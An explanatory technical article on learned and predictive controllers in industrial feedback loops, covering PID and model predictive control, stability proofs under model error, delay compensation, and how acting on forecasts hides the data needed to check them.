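# Machine-learning controllers that act on predictions in industrial feedback loops: stability, accountability and human oversight

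## The feedback loop and the parts that learned predictions replace

An industrial feedback loop repeatedly measures a process, compares the measurement with a target and corrects the difference. Refineries, cement works and power stations depend on these loops. Åström and Hägglund's *PID Control* (2020), a set of lecture notes from Lund University, reports a consultant's count of between 3,000 and 5,000 loops in an average paper mill. Most loops use reactive control, which acts on a deviation that instruments have already measured. Predictive control acts on a forecast of a deviation.

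Engineers have built predictive controllers since the 1970s, mostly using simple models fitted to individual plants. Machine learning now produces models and decision rules from operating data or from practice runs in a simulator, and at some plants the resulting software chooses targets or moves equipment on its own. A learned controller is software of this kind, whether it sets targets, moves equipment to meet them, or does both.

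### Five blocks and one column

*Validate and Enable Machine Learning in Industrial AI* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the conventional loop as five blocks: a supervisor, a controller, an actuator, a plant and a sensor. Such a loop can control the liquid level in a distillation column, which separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. Vapour rises, the heavier liquid runs down, and a heater at the base, called the reboiler, boils part of that liquid again. Liquid normally covers all the reboiler's heating tubes, according to the University of Waterloo's *Bottom Product Transcript*. The exposed tubes become dangerously hot if the level falls too far, and the reboiler floods if it rises too far.

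The column is the plant, control engineers' term for the process being controlled. The sensor measures a pressure difference in the liquid, which gives the level. The supervisor decides what the level should be, say 50 per cent of the measuring range, and passes this set point to the controller. The controller compares the set point with the measurement and computes a command. The actuator, a valve on the pipe that removes the bottom product, carries out the command. Opening the valve wider lowers the level, and narrowing the opening raises it. Either software or a person can fill the role of supervisor. The people in the control room are operators.

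The usual controller is a PID controller. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms that it adds together:

$$u(t) = k_p\,e(t) + k_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + k_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $u$ is the command and $e$ is the error signal, the set point minus the measurement. The three gains, $k_p$, $k_i$ and $k_d$, are numbers that an engineer tunes.

Suppose the level is at 54 per cent and rising by one point a minute. The error is −4. Opening the valve lowers the level, so the gains in this loop are negative. In this example they are $k_p = -2$, $k_i = -0.5$ per minute and $k_d = -1$ minute. The proportional term opens the valve by 8 points at once. The derivative term adds 1 point because the level is rising. The integral term adds another 2 points for every minute the error stays at −4.

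The integral term brings the level all the way back. A lasting error would make the integral grow without end, so the command could never settle. If the loop does settle, the error must therefore be zero. Åström and Hägglund state that this result holds only if a steady state exists. Whether one exists depends on the loop's stability.

The derivative term provides a short forecast. Its horizon is the ratio $k_d/k_p$, half a minute in the example. If the level kept rising at the same rate, the error half a minute from now would be −4.5, and the proportional term alone would then contribute 9 points. The proportional and derivative terms together contribute those 9 points now. Most industrial loops have no derivative term and so make no forecast. In a 2016 study of 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, which Åström and Hägglund cite, 94.4 per cent of the controllers had only the proportional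 and integral terms.

### The layers of a plant

One control loop often sits inside another, so the same software can be the controller in one loop and the supervisor of the other. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. *CE407 Separations*, a University at Buffalo lecture on distillation, gives an example in which the level controller changes the set point of a second loop instead of moving the valve directly. The second loop measures the flow of bottom product and moves the valve to hold that flow at the set point.

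The same pattern repeats at the scale of a whole plant. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) describes four layers, each of which sets targets for the one below. The last column of the table applies these layers to the distillation example.

| Layer | Acts about every | Decision for the column |
|---|---|---|
| Plant-wide optimisation | day | How much of each product the site should make |
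| Optimisation of one unit | hour | The most profitable purity and heat input |
| Control within limits | minute | Set points for flows and temperatures that keep the column inside its limits |
| Basic control | second | Valve positions that hold level and flow at their set points |

PID dominates the bottom layer. A Honeywell survey of more than 11,000 controllers, again reported by Åström and Hägglund, found PID feedback in 98 per cent of the regulatory loops in refining, chemicals and paper. More advanced controllers mostly work by changing the set points of these PID loops, so faults in the loops affect them too. The consultant who counted the paper-mill loops judged half of them ineffective or dysfunctional.

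Operators work alongside all four layers. Alarms alert them when a measurement crosses a limit, and they can switch a controller to manual and set its output by hand. One 1993 estimate in the Lund notes puts the share of installed controllers running in manual at more than 30 per cent. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), a simulation study of a chemical plant, starts every supervised run with the more advanced loops switched off because real plants often run that way. The evidence it cites for this also dates from the 1990s.

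The safety instrumented system is separate equipment, out of the operators' reach by design, that shuts the process down at a hard limit whatever the controller commands. The simulated plant in the 2026 study has a simple version of this protection, which halts everything if the reactor exceeds 3,000 kilopascals or 175 °C, or if the liquid level in any of three vessels leaves its permitted range. These limits still apply when a learned controller gives a bad command. They prevent an explosion or a burst vessel, but not a month of slightly impure product.

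### A vendor's claim about prediction

Zou and colleagues write that machine learning allows "predictions to take over many control functions" in both the supervisor and the controller of the five-block picture. They argue that a conventional controller needs an error before it can act, and that people usually react only once an outcome has appeared. Software that forecasts the outcome can change the settings beforehand to prevent a bad state, a process they call proactive.

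The authors all worked at Petuum, which was selling such a system to cement makers. They use that system, Petuum Optimum, as their example throughout the paper. They explain how the company built and tested it, but give no measured comparison between a plant that uses it and one that does not.

Optimum's prediction model uses a window of recent measurements and control settings to forecast how the production line will behave some minutes later. It is trained to minimise the squared difference between forecast and outcome. An optimiser then tries candidate settings on the model and sends the one with the best forecast to the plant's existing controllers. So the product, as its makers describe it, mainly does the supervisor's work. The paper provides much less support for the half of the claim that concerns the controller.

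The authors are also more cautious in the details than in the headline. They call it "unwise" to give a learned model full control of a plant with the technology as it stood in 2020, because the training data contains few examples of rare situations. When measurements leave their permitted bounds, conventional logic takes over from the model. A vendor who builds in this fallback control accepts that the forecasts will sometimes fail.

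The contrast between proactive software and reactive people is too simple. Skilled operators also anticipate, and control software was acting on forecasts decades before Petuum existed.

### Forecasting before machine learning

The simplest method is feedforward. If an upstream meter shows that more feed is coming to the column, the controller can open the bottom valve before the level changes. Feedforward needs only a measurable cause and a rough idea of its effect, so it works without machine learning.

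Badgwell (2010), in *Estimation of (The state of Model Predictive Control)*, reduces model predictive control, or MPC, to three questions for every control interval: where is the process going, where should it go, and how do you get it there? In the column, the computer would forecast the level, purity and heat use over perhaps the next half hour under different sequences of adjustments. It would choose the sequence that best meets the targets without breaking a limit, apply only the first adjustment, and then start again from fresh measurements. Repeating the process lets the computer regularly correct a forecast that has gone wrong.

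A textbook by Lee and Markus described this procedure in 1967. According to Qin and Badgwell, engineers at Shell Oil first applied their version in 1973, and a French group under Jacques Richalet presented its own applications in 1976. By 2010 Badgwell put the number of MPC applications in the process industries at 5,000 to 10,000. At a 1989 conference on MPC, using a PI controller (a PID controller without the derivative term) was compared to driving with your eyes on the rear-view mirror, and MPC was predicted to replace it soon. Instead, MPC came to be used in the layer above the old controllers, sending them set points.

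Richalet's group also recognized that steadier control is valuable mainly because it lets the supervisor move the set point closer to a limit, where the plant earns more, without crossing that limit. Operating closer to the limit leaves less room for model error, the difference between the model's forecast and the plant's actual behavior.

Fitting a model to data is not new either. Early users of MPC ran tests on the plant, recorded how it responded and estimated coefficients from the record. They then used these coefficients as weights and forecast the plant's behaviour as a weighted sum of past adjustments. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) points out that the process industries have used statistical and machine-learning techniques for decades.

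Data now determines more of the model than it used to. In the older models, an engineer chose a simple form and used data to set the numbers. A neural network can fit curved relationships among many measurements with hardly any physics built in. However, Lawrence and colleagues note that data-driven models in general may not hold far outside the conditions of their training data. Reinforcement learning, in which software improves a decision rule by trial and error, can drop the explicit forecast. The rule turns measurements directly into commands, and any prediction it makes is implicit, so an operator cannot read it as a predicted level.

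The range of decisions that companies hand over to machine learning has also changed. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) shows that learning can contribute at every layer of the plant by supplying the model, the set points or the control law.

### Three kinds of replacement

For the people who run a plant, the type of algorithm matters less than where its output goes. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, sorts its own AI products by where their output goes.

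In advisory mode, a model suggests set point changes, such as lowering the level target in the column from 50 to 46 per cent. The PID controller still runs the loop, and a suggestion takes effect only if the operator accepts it.

A model can also write set points. The 46 then goes straight to the controller, in automatic mode, while the operator watches. Optimum offers this as an option. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) describes a simulation of a newer version, in which a large language model set the purity targets of a distillation column every five minutes. Conventional controllers worked to meet those targets and held the liquid levels, and the language model never controlled an actuator directly. This is still an unusual role for a language model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational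 Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its domestic and foreign partner agencies, describes language models as typical of a company's business networks and predictive models as typical of the layers nearer the equipment.

The model can also move the valve itself. In January and February 2022, Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement-learning controller do this on a working distillation column for 35 days, with the existing interlocks, which block or stop unsafe operation, still in place. One of its tasks was to hold the liquid level. According to *"A world's first" is now routine*, Yokogawa's later account of the column, changes in the weather had made that hard for conventional control, and the software took over from operators who had been setting the valves by hand.

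Much of the research keeps the conventional controller. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) covers several methods in which a PID controller still operates the valve using its usual formula, and learning only tunes the gains.

Each decision that passes to a model makes it harder to tell whether the loop is stable, whether a person can intervene in time, and who is accountable for the outcome. In a stable loop, small disturbances stay small and the level settles near its target, which is harder to establish when the commands respond to a forecast that may be wrong. An operator can refuse advice before it has any effect, but a bad set point is already affecting the process by the time someone notices it, and a bad valve command may leave even less time to respond. Accountability is harder to assign if nobody at the plant chose the valve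 position and nobody at the vendor wrote the rule that produced it.

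## What stability theory says about acting on a forecast

Stability theory is the part of control engineering used to determine whether a feedback loop will settle. Most of it is older than machine learning, but it also applies to learned controllers if engineers can bound the learned model's error, which is often hard to do.

### Stability, Lyapunov functions and model error

The state of a plant, written $x_k$ at time step $k$, is the set of numbers that determines what the plant will do next under given commands. For the distillation column it would include levels, temperatures and compositions. An equilibrium $\bar x$ is a state that the loop never leaves if nothing disturbs it. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, call an equilibrium stable if every trajectory that starts close enough to it satisfies

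$$\|x_k-\bar x\|\le\gamma(\|x_0-\bar x\|)\quad\text{for all }k\ge 0,$$

where $\gamma$ is a continuous, strictly increasing function that equals zero at zero. A small push then causes only a small excursion, however long one waits. Operators also want the level to come back. Asymptotic stability adds this by replacing $\gamma$ with a bound $\beta(\|x_0-\bar x\|,k)$ that shrinks to zero as $k$ grows.

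Checking these definitions directly would mean following every trajectory forever. Aleksandr Lyapunov's method of 1892 needs only a single step. The engineer looks for a function $V$ that is zero at the equilibrium and grows with distance from it, then shows that every step lowers it:

$$V(x_{k+1})-V(x_k)\le-\alpha(\|x_k-\bar x\|),$$

where $\alpha$ is positive everywhere except at zero. The usual picture is a marble in a bowl. Friction drains the marble's energy, so it must end up at the bottom, and nobody has to compute its path. If a level error halves every minute, so that $x_{k+1}=0.5x_k$, the function $V=x^2$ works, because it falls by $0.75x_k^2$ each time. For a nonlinear plant with many variables there is no general recipe for finding $V$.

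Real plants also have disturbances, and every model is somewhat wrong. Schoellig and colleagues put both into one term, $w_k$. A loop is input-to-state stable if

$$\|x_k-\bar x\|\le\beta(\|x_0-\bar x\|,k)+\gamma\Big(\sup_{j<k}\|w_j\|\Big).$$

The effect of the starting point fades, while the second term remains for as long as the disturbance or model error does. The matching Lyapunov condition allows $V$ to rise a little when $w_k$ is large:

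$$V(x_{k+1})-V(x_k)\le-\alpha(\|x_k-\bar x\|)+\sigma(\|w_k\|).$$

Suppose the level's deviation from its set point follows $x_{k+1}=a\,x_k+w_k$, where $|a|<1$ and the model's error $w_k$ is never more than one percentage point of level per step. The level then ends up within $1/(1-|a|)$ points of its set point. This bound is 2 points if the controller halves the deviation at each step ($a=0.5$) and 10 points if it removes only a tenth ($a=0.9$).

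This calculation treats model error as external, but in practice the error depends on the state of the plant and on the controller's commands. If the error can reach a fraction $\delta$ of the present deviation, then $|x_{k+1}|\le(|a|+\delta)|x_k|$. This bound proves that the loop settles if $|a|+\delta<1$ and is inconclusive otherwise. Engineers call this a small-gain condition. Such conditions matter for forecasting controllers because a controller's own commands can increase its forecast error.

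### Why model predictive control can be stable

Finding the optimal plan over a limited horizon does not by itself make a loop stable. A plan that looks good for thirty minutes may leave the column in a state from which no acceptable plan exists at minute 31. The standard remedy is to constrain the end of the plan. *Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) is the usual reference, and Rawlings's lecture slides, *Nonlinear model predictive control* (2025), give the full proof.

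At state $x$ the computer chooses $N$ commands to minimise

$$V_N=\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_i,u_i)+V_f(x_N).$$

The stage cost $\ell$ penalises distance from the target and, usually, control effort. The terminal cost $V_f$ stands in for everything after the horizon. The plan must also end inside a terminal set $X_f$ around the target. Inside that set a simple backup rule $\kappa_f$ must exist that respects all the limits, keeps the state in the set, and lowers the terminal cost by at least the cost of the step:

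$$V_f\big(f(x,\kappa_f(x))\big)\le V_f(x)-\ell(x,\kappa_f(x)).$$

Here $f$ is the model that turns a state and a command into the next state. The proof then runs as follows.

1. The computer finds the best plan, which ends in $X_f$, and applies its first command.
2. At the next step, it could drop the command already used and add one command from the backup rule at the end. This shifted plan respects every limit and again ends in $X_f$. So if a permissible plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. Control engineers call this recursive feasibility.
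3. The shifted plan costs at least $\ell(x,u_0)$ less than the old one. It no longer includes the first step, and the condition on the terminal cost covers the added step.
4. The best new plan costs no more than the shifted plan, so the optimal cost falls by at least $\ell(x,u_0)$ per step.

The optimal cost is therefore a Lyapunov function. The proof also requires an upper bound on this cost, which Rawlings says is, surprisingly, the most involved part.

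One of Rawlings's examples uses the plant $x_{k+1}=x_k+u_k$, with commands between −1 and 1, a horizon of two steps and stage cost $\tfrac12(x^2+u^2)$. Here the terminal cost is $V_f=0.809x^2$, the backup rule is $u=-0.618x$, and the terminal set is all states between −1.618 and 1.618. From $x=3$ the best plan is −1 and then −1, which should take the state to 2 and then 1 at a total cost of 8.309, including 5 for the first step. At $x=2$ the shifted plan keeps the remaining −1 and adds the backup command −0.618. It costs 3.309, which is lower by exactly the cost of the first step. The optimal cost then drops to 0.809 and 0.118 as the state moves to 1 and 0.382.

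The slides use a terminal cost of $\tfrac12x^2$, which does not satisfy the condition. The loop still settles because the resulting controller is $u=-0.6x$ near the target. The conditions are therefore sufficient for stability but not necessary. Designers can also leave out the terminal set and rely on a long enough horizon, though proving stability then requires a different argument.

This argument assumes that the plant reaches the state the model predicted. If it reaches a different state, the shifted plan may no longer be permissible. In the example, a plan exists only for states up to 3.618. Suppose the state is 3.6, the command is −1 and an unmodelled inflow adds 1.1. The state becomes 3.7, from which no two-step plan reaches the terminal set, so the optimisation problem has no solution. When the error is small enough that a plan still exists, the cost function decreases by less than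 it does in the proof. This is the input-to-state condition with model error as $w_k$, so the loop stays near the target but may not reach it.

*On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) describes the assumption of a perfect model as "very strong and not acceptable" in most cases. The paper considers treating the whole mismatch between model and plant as a bounded disturbance on the output, but notes that if the bound is too large, the controller may find no permissible plan. A large bound also keeps the plant further from its limits, which sacrifices some of the profit that makes MPC attractive.

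### A correct delay and a wrong one

A small example shows what a forecast gains and what it risks. Let $x$ be the deviation of a tank level from its set point, and let each command take effect after a delay of two steps:

$$x(k+1)=x(k)+u(k-2).$$

A reactive controller uses $u(k)=-K\,x(k)$, where the gain $K$ sets how strongly it responds. Substituting $x(k)=z^k$ gives the characteristic equation $z^3-z^2+K=0$. The loop is stable when every root is smaller than 1 in absolute value, which requires $K<(\sqrt5-1)/2\approx0.618$. With a higher gain, the controller keeps responding to an error that its earlier commands have already corrected, and the level swings more and more widely.

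A predictive controller can take those earlier commands into account. Two of them are on their way but not yet visible in the level, so the forecast two steps ahead is

$$\hat x(k+2)=x(k)+u(k-2)+u(k-1).$$

With $u(k)=-K\,\hat x(k+2)$, the loop follows $x(k+3)=(1-K)\,x(k+2)$, which is stable for any $K$ between 0 and 2. At $K=1$, the controller removes the whole error in one step once the command arrives, so a level that starts at 1 goes 1, 1, 1, 0 and stays at 0. For this plant, the scheme is identical to the Smith predictor, a design published in 1957 that uses a model to remove the delay from the controller's calculation.

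Now suppose the true delay is three steps but the controller still assumes two. At $K=1$ it sends −1 at the start, as before. Three steps later the level should have dropped but still reads 1, because the command takes one more step to act. The forecast no longer counts that command as pending, so the controller treats the unchanged level as a new error and sends another −1. The level then reaches zero and stays there for three steps, so on a control-room screen the correction would appear to have worked. Then the second correction arrives and pushes the level to −1. By the seventeenth step the level is 3, and at the eighteenth it is −3.

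The characteristic equation for this loop is

$$z^4+(K-1)z^3-Kz+K=0,$$

which at $K=1$ becomes $z^4-z+1=0$. Its largest roots have an absolute value of 1.184, so the oscillation grows by about 18 per cent a step and doubles roughly every four steps. The table compares the two controllers. Its last two columns give the long-run change per step.

| Controller | Stable for $K$ below, delay 2 | Stable for $K$ below, delay 3 | $K=0.3$, delay 3 | $K=1$, delay 3 |
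|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.618 | 0.445 | shrinks 8% | grows 18% |
| Predictive, built for delay 2 | 2 | 0.682 | shrinks 23% | grows 18% |

At $K=0.3$ both controllers remain stable with the longer delay, and the predictive one still removes the error faster despite its wrong forecast. Forecasting alone therefore does not cause the instability. Prediction permits stronger action, which depends on the model being right. At $K=1$ the controller with the wrong forecast does no better than the one without a forecast. Assuming a longer delay as a precaution does not help either. If the true delay is one step and the controller assumes two, the error in the predictive loop at $K=1$ grows by 21 per cent a step.

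Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, derives a general version of this trade-off for linear controllers on stable plants. If the model is correct except for its delay, the loop remains stable when

$$|\ell_p-\ell_n|\;\|s\,\Phi_0(s)\|_\infty<1.$$

Here $\ell_p$ is the plant's delay and $\ell_n$ is the delay in the model. $\Phi_0$ describes how the output would follow the set point if there were no delay, and the double bars denote the largest value over all frequencies. Suppose the designer aims for the response $\Phi_0=1/(Ts+1)$, which closes 63 per cent of a gap in $T$ seconds. The condition then requires the delay error to be smaller than $T$. A loop designed to respond in ten seconds is guaranteed to tolerate delay errors under ten seconds, and a slower loop is guaranteed to tolerate larger ones. A similar calculation for the tank gives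 $K<0.667$, close to the exact limit of 0.682.

The assumed delay is easier to check in an industrial plant than in most other settings, because an engineer can change a command and time the response. The measurement may not stay valid, though, because the delay can vary with the flow rate. Liquid takes five minutes to pass through a pipe that holds 10 cubic metres at a flow of 2 cubic metres a minute, and ten minutes at half that flow.

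*Analysis and controller-design of time-delay systems using TDS-CONTROL. A tutorial and manual* (2023) warns that a control loop with a Smith predictor needs an accurate delay estimate to be stable in practice. In *Computer Aided Control System Design for Time Delay Systems using MATLAB* (2020), however, a Smith predictor tested on two plants that differed from its model performed only slightly worse and still outperformed a PI controller. These findings are compatible because the harm from a modelling error depends on the size of the error and how aggressively the controller acts.

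Wafi also simulates a controller trained by reinforcement learning on a model of a stable plant without delay, with its settings fixed after training. When the plant had a delay and a valve that tends to stick, the controller worked up to a delay of about 20 seconds and did worse beyond that. PID and another conventional design also deteriorated, and diverged at 300 seconds. On an unstable version of the plant, a Smith predictor greatly reduced the effect of the delay. Wafi treats these runs as evidence about the cases tested, not as proof of stability.

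### A slow supervisor above a fast PID loop

The tank has one controller and one delay. An industrial loop usually also has a supervisor, and the stability proof depends heavily on whether machine learning replaces only the supervisor or both the supervisor and the controller.

Suppose a PID loop halves the gap between a temperature and its set point every second. After ten seconds, about a thousandth of the gap remains. An engineer designing a supervisor that acts once a minute can therefore treat the temperature as equal to the set point. The engineer can prove stability in two parts, one for the PID loop with the set point held still and one for the supervisor with the PID loop already settled. The remaining gap enters the second proof as a disturbance.

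Suppose the supervisor has a target purity, and purity rises one for one with temperature in suitable units. The supervisor moves the set point by 1.5 times the remaining purity error, and each move takes effect one second after the measurement it is based on. If the supervisor waits a minute between moves, it overshoots, but each move halves the size of the error. If it applies the same rule every second, it adds new corrections before the old ones have taken effect, and the error grows by about 12 per cent a second. The rule and the PID loop are the same in both cases, so the instability comes from losing the separation of time scales.

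A learned controller that turns measurements directly into valve positions has no intermediate set point that an engineer could hold fixed, so a single stability proof has to cover the fast and slow behaviour together, for every state the plant may reach. Forecasting is also harder because errors can build up from one step to the next, and looking half an hour ahead takes 1,800 one-second steps, compared with 30 one-minute steps.

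A learned supervisor that picks a bad set point usually moves a stable loop to the wrong operating point, which leaves time for alarms and limits to work, but a bad rule for moving the valve can make the loop itself unstable within seconds. This is a good reason to prefer the design of Petuum's cement system, where the model mainly chooses set points, to that of JSR's column, where it moved the valves.

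A slow supervisor can still destabilise a plant. In the purity example, if it moves the set point by more than twice the error each minute, every correction will be larger than the last. The argument also depends on the PID loop working properly. A sticking valve or poor tuning can stretch the settling time from ten seconds to several minutes, and the paper-mill count suggests that badly working loops are common. Engineers can easily check the loop by periodically changing the set point and timing the response.

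### Guarantees by method

Schoellig and colleagues list examples of guarantees that researchers have obtained for the main families of learning methods, so a guarantee missing from the list may still be provable. The first two columns below condense their list, the third gives the main assumptions, and the last gives an assessment of what a plant could verify.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Can a plant check them? |
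|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model fitted to data | Robust stability; limits respected, sometimes with a stated probability | The plant is nearly linear where it runs; a bound on the fitting error | Largely, by tests near the usual operating point |
| Neural-network model | Stability, through bounds on how sharply the network responds | A bound on the gap between network and plant | The network by calculation; the gap only where data exist |
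| Gaussian process model | Limits respected with a stated probability; stability under further conditions | Prior assumptions about the plant's behaviour and the noise | Only indirectly |
| Predictive control directly from recorded data | Stability, robustness and limits respected | Sufficiently varied data; limited noise; usually a linear plant | Variety exactly; linearity in part |
| Model-free reinforcement learning | None intrinsic | None | There is nothing to check |
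| Model-based reinforcement learning | Safety, if the designer adds a certificate or a safety filter | The learned model is accurate enough for the addition to work | As for the model used |
| Neural network that imitates MPC | Limits respected despite imitation error | A bound on that error, plus everything the original MPC assumed | Imitation error by sampling |
| Learning that only tunes a PID controller | Whatever the PID structure provides | The tuned gains stay in the stable range | Yes, with ordinary loop tests |

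The entry for model-free reinforcement learning follows from how the method is trained. Training adjusts the decision rule to earn more reward, usually in a simulator, and uses no model of the plant on which to base a proof of stability. The reward usually falls when the level oscillates, so training often produces a rule that stabilises the plant, but it doesn't guarantee one. Wafi makes the same point about the algorithm in that study.

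Wafi gives a test that an engineer can apply to the finished rule if it acts on the full state without a Smith predictor. For a plant with one state variable, the test limits how sharply the rule may respond. On Wafi's stable benchmark plant, where a unit change in the command eventually changes the output by 3.8 units, the command may change by no more than about 0.26 for each unit change in the measurement. A rule that passes is stable for every constant delay, known or not, but it is so weak that, acting on the deviation alone, it removes less than half of a lasting disturbance. No rule can pass the test on a plant that is unstable without control.

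At the other end of the table, engineers can analyse a PID controller whose gains come from a learning method in the usual ways, because it is still a PID controller. Some gains are still unsafe. Even the reactive controller on the tank, which has the simplest structure possible, becomes unstable when its gain exceeds 0.618, but an engineer can calculate or measure that limit.

When predictive control works directly from recorded data, part of the assumption can be checked by calculation. If the plant is linear and noise-free, a varied enough record contains all its possible behaviour, and the rank of a matrix shows whether the record is varied enough. In an example by Schoellig and colleagues, a simulated car on flat ground needed at least 51 data points. With that many, the controller performed as well as a model predictive controller with a perfect model, and more data did not improve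 it. On bumpy ground with noisy measurements, it needed more data, and some error always remained.

Gaussian processes are statistical models that attach a margin of error to every forecast. In another of the tutorial's examples, such a model learned the shape of the terrain, and an MPC had to keep the car below a speed limit. When the controller ignored the margin, the car broke the limit. Keeping the predicted speed two standard deviations below the limit reduced the violations but worsened performance. Adding measurements from a stretch of terrain missing from the original data improved performance again, without violations. The margin also depends on the model's prior assumptions. Schoellig and colleagues show a case in which wrong assumptions made the forecasts both biased and overconfident. A plant that has never run in some operating region has no measurements there to reveal such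 errors.

### Proofs from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory defines "accurate enough" more precisely. *Exponential stability of data-driven nonlinear MPC based on input/output models* (2026) adapts the classic argument to a learned model. It first shows that the cost falls when the controller runs on the model instead of the plant, given a suitable combination of horizon and accuracy. It then shows that the cost also falls on the real plant if the model's error is small enough, so the deviation shrinks at a fixed percentage rate or faster.

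*Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) proves that a longer horizon need not require a better model. Errors accumulate along the forecast, but stability counteracts them, so one explicit bound on the mismatch can cover every horizon. The result is useful for MPC, but a plant's operator still has to show that the model meets the bound.

Noise weakens the conclusions. *Non-asymptotic Bounds of Learning-based Linear MPC With Input Constraints* (2026) considers linear plants with limited commands, models estimated from finite data, and noise that can occasionally be arbitrarily large. It proves practical stability, meaning roughly that the state settles into a region around the target rather than at the target.

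*Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) proves that trajectories receiving the same input converge towards each other, a stronger property than ordinary input-to-state stability. The result holds with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$, where $n$ is the number of state variables. With $\epsilon$ at 1 per cent and ten state variables, this is about 90 per cent. The proof also needs an upper bound on the complexity of the unknown part of the plant, which an engineer has to choose because no instrument measures it. According to the paper, all guarantees based on Gaussian processes depend on such a bound.

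Some methods guarantee stability only in the long run. The controller in *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) updates its model during operation and plans for the unfavourable values that the data have not yet ruled out. It recovers stability as its estimate converges on the true model, so the guarantee offers little assurance in the first weeks, when the model is at its worst. The paper also assumes recursive feasibility instead of proving it.

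Learning can also supply other parts of the classic proof. *Reference-Free Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control with Neural Certificates* (Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network on earlier runs and uses it as both the terminal set and the terminal cost, so the designer is spared the difficult job of constructing them. The paper proves recursive feasibility and stability under certain assumptions, and the network must satisfy a decrease condition, like the one on the terminal cost, at every state in the region treated as safe. The method also assumes the plant's dynamics are known, so it does not address model error.

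Wu and Drgoňa (2026), in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, train a complete decision rule offline, with a model of the plant built into the training. They prove that a finite number of training samples can be enough to guarantee that the rule respects its limits. In their simulations, violations fell to zero as the number of samples grew. The theorem assumes that an acceptable course of action exists from every permitted starting state, and it bounds how sharply the model and the rule can respond. It does not guarantee that the plant settles at a target, so a level could stay between limits of 40 and 60 per cent and still oscillate all day.

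The condition that causes the most trouble in practice is that the model's error must stay below a bound at every state the controller may reach. Suppose an engineer compares 1,000 independent forecasts with what the plant did and finds no error above the bound. The engineer can then be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of such errors is below about 0.3 per cent. A controller that acts every second makes 86,400 decisions a day, so an error rate of 0.3 per cent would still mean about 260 large errors a day. The estimate holds only while the plant runs as it did when the engineer collected the data.

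Some designs try to rely less on the model. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024) describes neural controllers whose structure keeps the loop stable, so they can be trained mainly for performance. But the controller contains a copy of the plant model, and if that copy is inexact, stability requires further conditions on the learned part.

*Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) adds a second, reactive controller to the MPC to keep the error between the output and its target inside a band fixed in advance. Most of the proof does not depend on which model the MPC uses. A better model should make the control smoother or cheaper, but keeping the error inside the band depends on actuators strong enough to deliver the correction, not on accurate forecasts. Engineers can look up the actuators' strength on a data sheet and test it.

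## What happens to the data when a controller prevents what it predicts

Most stability results for learned controllers need a bound on model error, and engineers estimate that error by comparing forecasts with what the plant then did. This works while the model only forecasts, but once a controller acts on the forecasts, it changes the outcomes that engineers would use to check them.

### A hundred warnings and two excursions

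Suppose a model predicts 100 times in a year that the column's level is about to leave its permitted range. The controller moves the valve each time, and the level leaves the range twice. The interventions may have prevented 98 excursions. If the model is poor, they may have prevented none, because only two excursions were ever going to happen. They may even have caused those two. The record would be the same in every case, because the controller acted on every prediction.

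Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a forecast performative if acting on it influences the outcome. In their opening example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast that triggers prevention makes the predicted outcome less likely, so a good warning can look like a false alarm.

The direct remedy is to take no action on a small random sample of warnings. Suppose the controller ignores 20 of the 100 warnings. If 15 excursions follow, the rate without action is about 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 51 to 91 per cent. If only two excursions followed the 80 warnings it acted on, the interventions clearly work. If instead only one excursion follows the 20 ignored warnings, the rate is about 5 per cent, with an interval from almost zero to 25 per cent.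 Most of the warnings were then false alarms, though 20 cases are too few to show whether the interventions help at all.

The warnings left without action have to be chosen at random. Operators in advisory mode also leave some warnings alone, but they tend to pick ones that look harmless, and few excursions would follow those anyway.

Plant operators may well refuse such a trial. If the model is good, the trial lets about 15 preventable excursions happen, and nobody should ignore overpressure warnings at random. The trial is easier to defend for a limit on product quality than for a safety limit. A milder version delays the action by a minute or two and checks whether the level has started to move as forecast. Engineers can also record the model's forecasts before they connect it to the plant, although that evidence becomes less reliable as the equipment ages.

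### What feedback hides

If a controller always responds to the same situation with the same action, the data contain no example of that situation without that action. The model then cannot learn from the data what happens without the action, even if it receives the controller's actions as an extra input. Control engineers have studied this problem since at least the 1970s as closed-loop identification, which means estimating a plant's behaviour from data recorded while a controller is running.

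Let $y$ be the deviation of a level from its set point, $u$ the command and $e$ random noise. The plant follows

$$y(k+1)=a\,y(k)+b\,u(k)+e(k),$$

where $a$ is the share of a deviation that remains after one step without control, and $b$ is the effect of the command. The controller uses $u(k)=-K\,y(k)$. Substituting gives

$$y(k+1)=(a-bK)\,y(k)+e(k).$$

The data therefore determine only $a-bK$. The table compares two plants under a controller with $K=1$.

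| | Stable plant | Unstable plant |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.9 and 0.5 | 1.4 and 1.0 |
| Share of a deviation left after one step, controller on | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Share left after one step, controller off | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Deviation of 1 after ten steps, controller off | 0.35 | 28.9 |

Both plants fit the closed-loop record equally well, as does every other pair with $a=0.4+b$, and a longer record would not help.

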